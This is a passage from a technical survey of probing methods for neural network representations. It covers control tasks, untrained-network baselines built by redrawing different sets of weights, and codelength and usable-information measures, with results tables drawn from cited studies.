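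An equal search can still be too narrow. Of the 1,010 probes that Johny and Sankoorikal selected in their tuning, 864 used a setting at the edge of the range, which suggests that better settings may lie outside it. Logistic regression with a penalty, run until it converges, is one way to simplify the search. It has a single best solution, so the learning rate and stopping rule no longer matter, and only the penalty needs tuning.

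### Control tasks and selectivity

A well-tuned probe may still owe much of its score to memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word keeps a random tag, measures how much a probe can memorise. They drew the tags in roughly the proportions of the real ones, so that neither task was easier to guess. They then defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

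On the first layer of ELMo, they obtained these figures:

| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe's 1,000 hidden units mostly added capacity to memorise. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reduce that capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of it and lowered the score on the real task by only 0.1 points.

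A control task and an untrained copy change different parts of the experiment:

| | Control task | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Kept | Replaced by one with random weights |
| Labels | Replaced by random ones | Kept |
| Result | Selectivity | Gap |
| What it measures | How far the real score exceeds what memorisation can achieve | How much the score rises when trained weights replace random ones |

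High selectivity does not show that pre-training was responsible. With a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, against 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Running the real and control tasks on both the trained and untrained networks is therefore more informative than comparing only the tasks or only the networks.

The random labels should be predictable from whatever shortcut the probe might use, which need not be word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examine activations from a language model's written reasoning and predict whether inserting them into another run will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations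 at the same position. At the layers they focused on, all 50 probes trained on the real labels beat their controls.

They also gave each control probe the penalty they had chosen for the real probe. This choice suits a control task, which measures what a particular probe can memorise. Reusing the penalty would be wrong for an untrained copy, whose vectors may need a different one.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, because the task gives each word a fixed tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* disputes the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. The prompt-based probe in that study scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as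 selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Accuracy on the random tags fell when a randomly initialised network replaced the trained one, so the trained network must have helped with the memorising. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the network as well as the probe.

### Comparing representations at many levels of complexity

Any single choice of probe is open to challenge, because simple probes favour representations that make word identity obvious, while very powerful ones can hide differences between representations. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted many probes to each representation in *Pareto Probing* and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto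 hypervolume, summarises how well a representation does across the whole range of probe complexity.

They measured complexity in three main ways: the rank of the probe's weight matrix, its nuclear norm, and the training-set accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values and measures the overall size of the weights. Larger activations need smaller weights, so differences in activation scale can distort it. Accuracy on shuffled labels comes closest to effective capacity because it shows how much a probe can memorise from a given representation.

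For the shuffled-label measure, they trained 50 probes for each combination of language, representation and task, with zero to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units. On English part-of-speech tags, the hypervolume was 0.79 for BERT, 0.75 for fastText and 0.70 for random word vectors. When they used the nuclear norm to measure complexity, fastText beat BERT at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

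Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a task to distinguish between the representations, so they turned to dependency parsing, the task of finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They removed the parser's component for processing context, so that it had to rely on context already in the representations. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random word vectors 0.39. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where fastText scored 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

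The random vectors in this study are fixed, one per word, and don't come from an untrained BERT. They have no layers to add context, so BERT's lead of 0.18 in English combines the effects of its architecture and its pre-training. Plotting the same curves for an untrained BERT would separate the two effects.

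## Which weights are redrawn, and what each choice isolates

Researchers can build an untrained BERT by redrawing all of its weights or only some of them, and they can draw the new weights from different distributions. Each version keeps something different from the trained network, so comparing it with that network isolates a different effect of pre-training.

| Version of the copy | What it keeps from the trained network | What the gap measures |
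|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | The architecture only | Everything that pre-training contributed |
| Later layers redrawn | The embedding layer | What training added to the embeddings in later layers |
| Embeddings alone redrawn | The later layers | How far the trained layers depend on their own embeddings |
| Later layers made of random orthogonal matrices | Usually the embedding layer | What the later layers learned, compared with random layers that lose little information |
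| Weights redrawn with the trained mean and variance | The typical size of each layer's weights | What the arrangement of the weights contributes, apart from their size |
| Trained weights shuffled | Every weight's value, but not its position | The same, for a copy with exactly the same set of values |
| Step-0 checkpoint | The weights that training started from | What one particular training run changed |

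### Redrawing every weight

The simplest copy has new random weights in every layer, including the embedding layer. Researchers usually draw them using the same rule that initialises the architecture before training. One common rule picks each weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the width of the layer. Researchers can repeat the draw any number of times.

When every weight is redrawn, the gap in probe accuracy reflects everything that pre-training changed, from the word vectors to the last layer. This comparison can support a claim about the network as a whole, but it can't show which part was responsible. Suppose a probe for tense gets 90% on a pre-trained network and 70% on a fully redrawn copy. All 20 points could come from the embedding layer, because training tends to give words with similar uses similar vectors.

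### Keeping the trained embeddings

Researchers can separate the contribution of the trained embeddings from that of the later layers by keeping the trained embedding layer and redrawing only the later layers. If a probe scores 90% on the trained network, 70% on a fully redrawn copy and 84% on this partly redrawn copy, training the later layers added 6 of the 20 points, and the trained embeddings account for the other 14.

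Several well-known studies from 2019 used this version, including Hewitt and Liang's work on ELMo. At the time, many language encoders were recurrent networks on top of trained word vectors. Transformers have since replaced them, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning still applies.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for grammatical trees in ELMo and BERT. In a dependency tree, which links each word to the one it depends on, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences, and predicts the distance between words i and j as

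‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ is the representation of word i. The researchers then joined up each sentence using the links with the smallest total predicted distance, and counted how many matched the true tree. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree as ‖Bhᵢ‖², which gives a guess at the root, the word at the top.

| Representation | Correct links, % | Correct root, % |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no network | 48.9 | 2.9 |
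| ELMo's word embeddings | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Average of those embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Random LSTM layer on those embeddings | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo's first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The share of correct links rises by 50.2 points from ELMo's embeddings to its first LSTM layer. A random LSTM layer of the same width provides 33.0 of those points, and training that layer adds the other 17.2. Much of the 33.0 probably comes from word order, since linking each word to the next in a chain gets 48.9% of links right without any network. Hewitt and Manning looked at the trees from the random layer and found that they were mostly simple departures from that chain.

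The random LSTM is described as having all of ELMo's capacity but none of its training. That is true only of the recurrent layer, because the embeddings underneath came from ELMo. The baseline is less useful for BERT, whose 22.7-point lead over it also reflects a different architecture and different embeddings.

In *No Training Required*, John Wieting and Douwe Kiela also used trained word vectors, despite the title, and placed three kinds of random encoder on top of them. The first applied one random projection to every word vector and pooled the results, the second was a random LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words gradually fades. They compared these with two trained encoders: InferSent, which was trained on labelled pairs of sentences, and SkipThought, which was trained for about a month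 to predict neighbouring sentences.

Across ten tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection, InferSent scored an average of 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder for each task, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. Choosing the best of three random encoders for each task somewhat understates the benefit of training. InferSent led the random LSTM, the only one of the three with its architecture, by an average of 2.8 points. SkipThought also used older word vectors than the random encoders did, so its deficit can't be attributed to its own training.

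The random encoders did best on tasks that depend on particular words. In Conneau and colleagues' word-content task, the simple random projection scored 97.1%, against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. Training helped more with word order. SkipThought detected swapped words with 69.4% accuracy, 6.5 points above the best random encoder, although InferSent scored only 57.3%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same design to a transformer to test whether pythia-160m, a small open language model, represents where places are. The researchers passed place names through the network, averaged the activations over each name's tokens, and fitted a penalised linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. They then built 100 copies of the network that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the transformer blocks.

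The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so a good deal of geographic information was available before the first block. In the random copies, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers outscored those of the random copies by much more than the copies differed from one another.

Part of that lead exists because the random blocks made the coordinates harder to read. A network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would beat the random copies by about 0.07 without computing anything, so it helps to compare the trained layers with the embeddings as well as with the random blocks. If the trained last layer had scored 0.47, for example, it would be 0.09 above the random copies but only 0.02 above the embeddings.

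Whether the untrained copy should keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim being tested. A fully redrawn copy is the right comparison for the claim that the model learned geography, because the embeddings are also a product of pre-training. For the claim that the later layers work out where places are, the copy should keep the embeddings, since otherwise information already in the embeddings would be attributed to those layers.

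### Redrawing the embeddings alone

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, came close to the opposite design. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using nearly 400,000 pairs of sentences. Some encoders started with GloVe word vectors and others with random ones, and training updated the vectors in both cases. The researchers then froze the encoders and probed them for three properties. These are the results for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence:

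| Probe accuracy, % | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Started with random word vectors | 61.4 | 67.7 | 63.9 |
| Started with GloVe vectors | 82.5 | 76.5 | 72.3 |

Training the word vectors beforehand added 21.1 points on tense, even after the encoder had trained on a large task. As in Conneau and colleagues' tense task, the probes couldn't get these points by memorising verbs. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing this kind of encoder measures the word vectors' training and the encoder's together.

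Both encoders learned the inference task, so neither is an untrained copy, and each could adapt its later layers to the vectors it started with. In the strict version of this design, researchers redraw only the embedding table of a trained network. The later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training, and may handle them worse than random layers would.

In the invented tense example, suppose that such a copy scores 65%:

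| | Trained later layers | Random later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings | 90% | 84% |
| Random embeddings | 65% | 70% |

How the full 20-point gap is divided depends on which weights are redrawn first. Redrawing the later layers and then the embeddings attributes 6 points to the layers and 14 to the embeddings. The reverse order attributes 25 points to the embeddings and minus 5 to the layers. The results differ because training adapted the two parts to each other, and neither order is more correct. A low score after redrawing only the embeddings therefore shows that the trained layers depend on their usual input, but not how much of the property was in the embeddings. Researchers can measure that more directly by probing the embedding layer itself.

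### Random orthogonal layers

An ordinary random matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and may shrink a few almost to nothing. A square orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so researchers who want their random layers to lose as little information as possible can use random orthogonal matrices.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, kept ELMo's first layer, which builds a vector for each word from its letters, and replaced all the weights above it with random orthogonal matrices. Such a copy can still lose information, because the LSTM's nonlinear steps do not preserve lengths and a matrix that isn't square can be orthogonal only along its smaller dimension.

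The probes predicted labels for words and phrases, such as parts of speech, grammatical relations and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the probe finds. Averaged over the tasks, the word layer alone scored 75.4 and the full ELMo 84.4. The random orthogonal layers improved clearly on the word layer, but by less than 3 points. The learned weights accounted for more than 6 points, over 70% of the 9-point rise.

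In another baseline, Tenney and colleagues gave the word-layer probe a small convolution, trained along with it, that covered each word and its two immediate neighbours. This closed 72% of the gap between the word layer and the full ELMo. Much of what ELMo's learned weights added therefore seems quite simple, since a probe could get it from adjacent words once it had trained weights for combining them.

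ELMo's advantage was clearer over longer distances. When labelling the grammatical relation between two words, it scored only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. The scores of the convolution and the random orthogonal copy fell rapidly with distance. An average over all pairs would hide this difference, because most related words are close together.

Multiplying a finished representation by a random orthogonal matrix, instead of redrawing weights, can't produce a useful gap for a linear probe. If h becomes Qh, a probe with weights w can switch to Qw and make exactly the same predictions, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Qw also has the same length as w, so the usual penalty on weight length doesn't change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists such rotations among possible comparisons. They are useful for testing claims about individual neurons,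 since a rotation mixes the neurons together.

### Keeping the size of the trained weights

Training usually changes the size of a network's weights as well as their arrangement, and size alone can affect a probe's score. In a transformer, larger weights make each block's updates larger relative to the embedding. Suppose that the embedding has length 1 and that 12 random blocks add two updates each, all of length u. Random vectors in a wide space are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths roughly add up. The embedding's share of the final squared length is then about

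1 / (1 + 24u²)

With u = 0.1 the share is 81%, and with u = 0.5 it is 14%. A probe that relies on recognising the word will probably do better on the copy with u = 0.1, although neither copy has learned anything. Real random transformers don't match this calculation exactly, because attention makes the updates for different tokens more similar.

Researchers can match the sizes by drawing each layer's new weights from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained ones. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, used this method to find out why pre-training on everyday photographs helps with medical images. They took ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, and trained it to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The scores are ROC-AUC, as a percentage, for different numbers of training images:

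| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| Random, with the trained mean and variance | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Ordinary random weights | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |

With 10,000 images, a network starting from pre-trained weights scored 1.5 points higher than one starting from ordinary random weights. Random weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the pre-trained ones contain no learned features, but they still gave 1.1 of those points. With 100,000 images, the gap almost disappeared. Matching the mean and variance also made the network learn much faster.

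All the layers continued to train in this experiment, so it was not a probing experiment. Good weight sizes could help by making that training easier, which can't happen in a frozen network. Raghu and colleagues also ran a version closer to probing, in which they froze the lower layers and trained only the layers above. Pre-trained lower layers then did much better than random ones on the retinal photographs, though the lead was much smaller on chest X-rays. The random layers had ordinary random weights, so some of the lead could still come from weight size. Testing a frozen copy whose random weights have the trained mean and variance would show whether it does.

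Image networks often contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages stored during training. Researchers who redraw the weights must decide whether to reset these averages or keep them. Raghu and colleagues reset them to neutral values. They also tried copying the trained averages, which gave the slowest learning of the options they compared. The choice probably matters more in a frozen copy, where the stored averages would describe activations that the new weights do not produce.

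A normal distribution can match the mean and variance of the trained weights but still differ in shape, as it did for ResNet-50's first layer. Shuffling the trained weights avoids this problem because it keeps every value and changes only its position. Raghu and colleagues found that a network with shuffled weights learned roughly as fast as one with normally distributed weights, so the exact shape made little difference in their experiments.

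Both methods destroy the correlations between weights, and so also destroy the pattern in which each matrix stretches some directions of its input and squeezes others. That pattern affects a probe's effective capacity. A stricter copy would keep each matrix's singular values, which set the amounts of stretching, and randomise only the directions.

### The step-0 checkpoint

Some developers publish a step-0 checkpoint, which contains the weights their network had before its first training step. Rubin and colleagues used one in their test of introspection. With this checkpoint, researchers don't have to guess how the developers drew the starting weights, and the trained and untrained networks differ only in what that training run changed. However, there is often only one such checkpoint to compare with, and its weights have their starting magnitudes rather than their trained ones.

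Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared this version with two others on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They made one by redrawing every weight with the trained mean and variance, and the other in the same way but keeping the trained embeddings. They used sparse autoencoders instead of labelled probes. These are networks that learn to reconstruct activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

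Researchers hope that each latent will match a recognisable concept. To test this, they give a language model examples of text that activates a latent, and the model writes an explanation of what the examples have in common. It then receives new examples with some tokens marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The more accurate its judgements, the more interpretable the latent is taken to be.

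In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained network, whether or not the copies kept the trained embeddings. In the smallest models, the random copies scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones.

A further control kept all the trained layers but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Since random layers were enough for a high score when each token had a consistent vector, the score seems to depend heavily on recognising tokens. This also explains why redrawing an embedding table once is a much milder change than drawing new noise at every occurrence, because each token still has the same vector wherever it appears.

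The step-0 checkpoint resembled the trained network less closely than the two redrawn copies did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect the size of the weights is responsible, since only the redrawn copies matched the trained network in weight size.

A different measure did separate the trained network from the random copies. For each latent, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy

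H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 bits if the latent responds to a single token, and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained networks the entropy rose with depth, so later latents were less tied to particular words. In the random copies it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that their latents mostly picked out one token or a few, even in the last layers.

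## How probe training data and the scoring rule change the gap

The measured gap between a pre-trained network and its untrained copy depends on how many labelled examples researchers give the probe. The pre-trained network often scores much higher when there are few examples, but the two can score almost the same when there are many, because the probe can then learn the labels of individual words from random vectors.

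A word that makes up one in 10,000 words of text has about a 63% chance of appearing in a training set of 10,000 words. If it doesn't appear, a probe on random embeddings can only guess its part of speech, while a probe on trained embeddings can infer it from words with similar vectors. In a training set of a million words, the word appears about 100 times, and both probes can learn its usual tag.

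If the pre-trained and untrained networks both keep distinct inputs distinct, their representations contain the same information about the labels, so a flexible enough probe with unlimited data would score equally well on both. A linear probe's best possible score can differ between the two networks, in which case the gap levels off as training data grows but doesn't reach zero.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, trained probes on 50 amounts of data, from a single example to a whole annotated corpus. On English parts of speech, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data grew. Both methods give each word one fixed vector, so they hold the same information and differ only in how much data a probe needs to extract it. With very little data on grammatical relations, probes on BERT and similar networks overfitted and did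 worse than a guess based on the label frequencies. A gap can therefore be small because the probe has either too few labels to learn anything or plenty of them.

### Cutting the labels to 1%

Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs to predict the next word, translate English into German, predict a neighbouring sentence or reproduce the input. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, except those for translation, which had at most 5 million. They then froze the networks and probed them for parts of speech and CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with the words around it. A verb that needs an object has a different supertag from one that doesn't. There are 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 part-of-speech tags.

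Each probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% of them, then on 1%, which is at most about 500 sentences. The table shows the best LSTM layer in each case, and the better of two untrained networks.

| Accuracy, % | Part of speech, all labels | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
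| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Translation, 5 million sentences | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Two-way language model, 63 million | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Language model's lead over untrained | 3.1 | 5.5 | 20.3 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 21.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, training the probe on 1% of the labelled data instead of all of it lowered the language model's score by 2.1 points and the untrained network's by 19.3. The language model with 1% of the data still outscored the untrained network with all of it, so pre-training raised the score more than a hundredfold increase in labelled data did. On supertagging, pre-training raised the score more than a tenfold increase did, but less than a hundredfold increase did.

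The amount of probe training data can also change the sign of the gap. On part-of-speech tagging, a network trained to reproduce 15 million sentences scored 0.7 points below the untrained network when the probe was trained on all the labels, but 7.8 points above it when the probe was trained on 1% of them.

With 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM also did worse than its own random embeddings, which scored up to 79.5%. Context from the untrained LSTM helps a probe with plenty of labels tell the noun "love" from the verb, but with few labels it probably makes the word harder to recognise. Training the embeddings made no difference when the probe had all the labels, but with 1% of them the language model's embeddings scored 89.7%.

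Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained networks were memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags, so they tested how well a probe could use the LSTM's state at one word to name the word a fixed number of positions away, out of about 1,000 moderately common words. The untrained networks did better than the trained ones on this test. Within the untrained networks, the first layer was better than the second for immediate neighbours, and the second was better for more distant words.

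Memorisation would explain why the tagging probes on untrained networks scored so much lower when labelled training data was scarce, but the test doesn't prove that these probes relied on neighbouring words.

### Scoring the whole curve in bits

A researcher could report a gap of 3.1 or 20.3 points from the same two networks, and both figures would be correct. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a single score that covers every amount of probe training data.

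Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of n inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to a label, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. A label with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, and one with 1% takes 6.6 bits.

Bob can't fit a probe to labels he hasn't received, so Alice sends them in blocks. For the first t₁ labels there is no fitted probe. Each of the K possible labels gets the same probability and costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then fit the same probe to those labels, using the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They refit the probe to everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online codelength:

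L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels, i runs from 1 to the last probe used, and j runs over the block that pᵢ encodes, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Blier and Ollivier had already used this kind of code in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) to measure how well neural networks compress data.

Suppose there are 1,600 labels of four kinds, and that probes trained on all of them get 90% right in both arms. These are invented costs for sending the labels:

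| Labels sent | Probe fitted to | Bits per label, pre-trained | Bits per label, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 801–1,600 | First 800 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total bits** | | **1,040** | **1,480** |

The two arms reach the same final accuracy, but the untrained arm's codelength is 440 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. The codelength is the area under the curve of the probe's loss against the number of labels, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*.

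If Bob had the final probe from the start, and it needed 0.5 bits per label, Alice could send all the labels in 800 bits. Learning the probe accounts for the remaining 240 bits in one arm and 680 in the other. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the size of the probe. Their argument was informal, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the remainder is an upper bound on one kind of description length for the trained weights.

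### Codelengths for trained and random ELMo

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with the kind of copy that Tenney and colleagues had used, with random orthogonal layers above the trained word layer. These are the results for the first layer above the words, with the trained network's figure before the random copy's:

| Task | Accuracy, % | Codelength, kilobits | Ratio of errors | Ratio of codelengths |
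|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
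| Relations such as instrument and user | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Voita and Titov argue that large differences in codelength can be hidden when only accuracy is measured. Judging by the last two columns, much of this contrast seems to come from the scale. On parts of speech, the random copy needs 53% more bits. Its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower, but that means about twice as many errors. Across the seven tasks, codelength and error rate separate the two networks about equally well.

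Codelength is more useful when accuracy is misleading, as it was on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's word layer, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random tags took 302, because the probe had to learn the random tags word by word. Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. ELMo's two upper layers also kept the same order by codelength across five random seeds, while their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

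They also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The two codes usually agreed, but on coreference the random layer had a longer online code than the word layer beneath it (65 kilobits against 60) and a shorter variational code (54.5 against 57.4). Random context therefore appeared to help on that task only under the variational code.

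### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, formalised ease of extraction in a different way, by limiting which predictors an observer may use. Let V be the set of allowed predictors. For a linear probe, V contains every choice of weights and offsets. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing a representation R is

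H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) that predictors f in V can approach

Usable information is the reduction from H_V(Y), the uncertainty when the predictor can't see R:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Usable information can differ from mutual information, as the four corners of a square show. Suppose each corner is equally likely and opposite corners share a label. No linear probe on the two coordinates can do better than giving each label a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. Adding the third coordinate from a ReLU unit, as before, raises the usable information to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

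Computation can create usable information, so the objection that a network can't add information to its input holds for mutual information but not for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. The encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader with limited computing power can find the topic only from the plain text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

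Random layers can create usable information as well, since a random ReLU unit could have supplied the extra coordinate. Pre-training's contribution is therefore the difference between the arms:

I_V(pre-trained → Y) − I_V(untrained → Y) = H_V(Y | untrained) − H_V(Y | pre-trained)

The H_V(Y) terms cancel, so researchers can estimate the difference by subtracting one probe's average test loss from the other's. The result applies only to the chosen V. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how the network represents the property, for example, that it does so linearly.

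Usable information does not depend on how many examples it takes to find the best predictor. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits per label in both arms of the invented example, the arms have equal usable information even though their codelengths differ by 440 bits. Estimating usable information still takes data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks as 1/√N for N examples and is larger for more flexible predictors.

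### What a representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score can hide what the representation contributes. For example, a representation might record only whether a word's part of speech in a sentence is unusual for that word. A probe would tag words badly from this alone, and much better from the word's identity. The subtraction would make the representation look useless, although it supplies information that word identity lacks.

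Hewitt and colleagues' method, conditional probing, gives the probe both. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the representation R, and another receives B joined to a string of zeros of the same length. The result is

score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

If the score is the negative of the loss in bits, this estimates how much usable information R adds to B.

With linear probes and ELMo's embeddings as the baseline, ordinary subtraction gave a part-of-speech gain of 0.20 bits for the first LSTM layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's deficit relative to the first arose because information already in the embeddings was harder to read there. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that wasn't in the embeddings lasted into much deeper layers than it appeared to with ordinary subtraction. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning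 did not change the trend across layers.

Conditional probing can also use the untrained copy's representation as the baseline, and the result then measures what the pre-trained network adds to random layers. With the best possible probes, this result can't be negative, because a probe given both representations can ignore the pre-trained one. Conditional probing therefore can't detect that training made a property harder to read, and researchers still need the ordinary gap to detect this. Negative results do occur with limited data, when the extra inputs cause the probe to overfit.

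Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, applied conditional probing to networks that generate human movement by gradually removing noise. At each step, the network produces an estimate of the finished motion. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe predicted the final motion's balance better from an internal layer (an R² of 0.84) than from that estimate (0.72), which made it seem that the layer contained information missing from the estimate. With carefully tuned, more flexible probes, the estimate alone reached 0.89, and adding the layer gained nothing. Ghorbani also found that too little training data could reverse the comparison, as had happened in a pilot study. This comparison did not involve an untrained network, but a gap between pre-trained and untrained networks has the same weakness if it is measured with only one kind of probe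 and one amount of data.

### How far codelength depends on the set-up

Voita and Titov concluded that researchers using codelength do not need to search for the right probe settings. But their ten settings all used probes with one or two hidden layers, so they did not test whether a linear probe would give the same ranking.

The size of the dataset can also change the ranking. When Whitney and colleagues measured part-of-speech codelengths for ELMo's layers, the embedding layer's codelength was 12% shorter than the first LSTM layer's with 461 labelled examples, but 76% longer with 474,838. They also describe a constructed case in which one representation is a noisy copy of the label and the other is the raw input, which determines the label through a complicated rule. The noisy copy is useful immediately but never allows perfect predictions, whereas the raw input does after many examples.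 Similarly, a pre-trained network that had discarded some detail could perform worse than its untrained copy once the dataset was large enough.

Block sizes affect the gap because the first block is sent at the uniform rate, which adds the same number of bits in both arms. If Alice sends 200 labels at that rate instead of 100 in the invented example, the totals become 1,140 and 1,500 bits, and the difference falls from 440 to 360. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) notes that any code with blocks gives only an upper bound on the length of a code that refits the probe after every label. Voita and Titov limited the problem by starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount each time. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also recommends exponentially growing blocks, since the loss tends to fall steadily with each doubling of the data.

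The order of the examples adds noise to codelengths, especially in small datasets. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages them over 10 random reshuffles to reduce this noise.

Researchers can make their results less dependent on one kind of probe by using several, though the results still depend on which probes they include. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Alice picks the model, out of M, that gives the shortest code for each block and uses log₂ M bits to tell Bob which one she picked. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) instead combine the probes' predictions and change the weights as the data grows, because the best probe for 100 examples is often not the best for 10,000.

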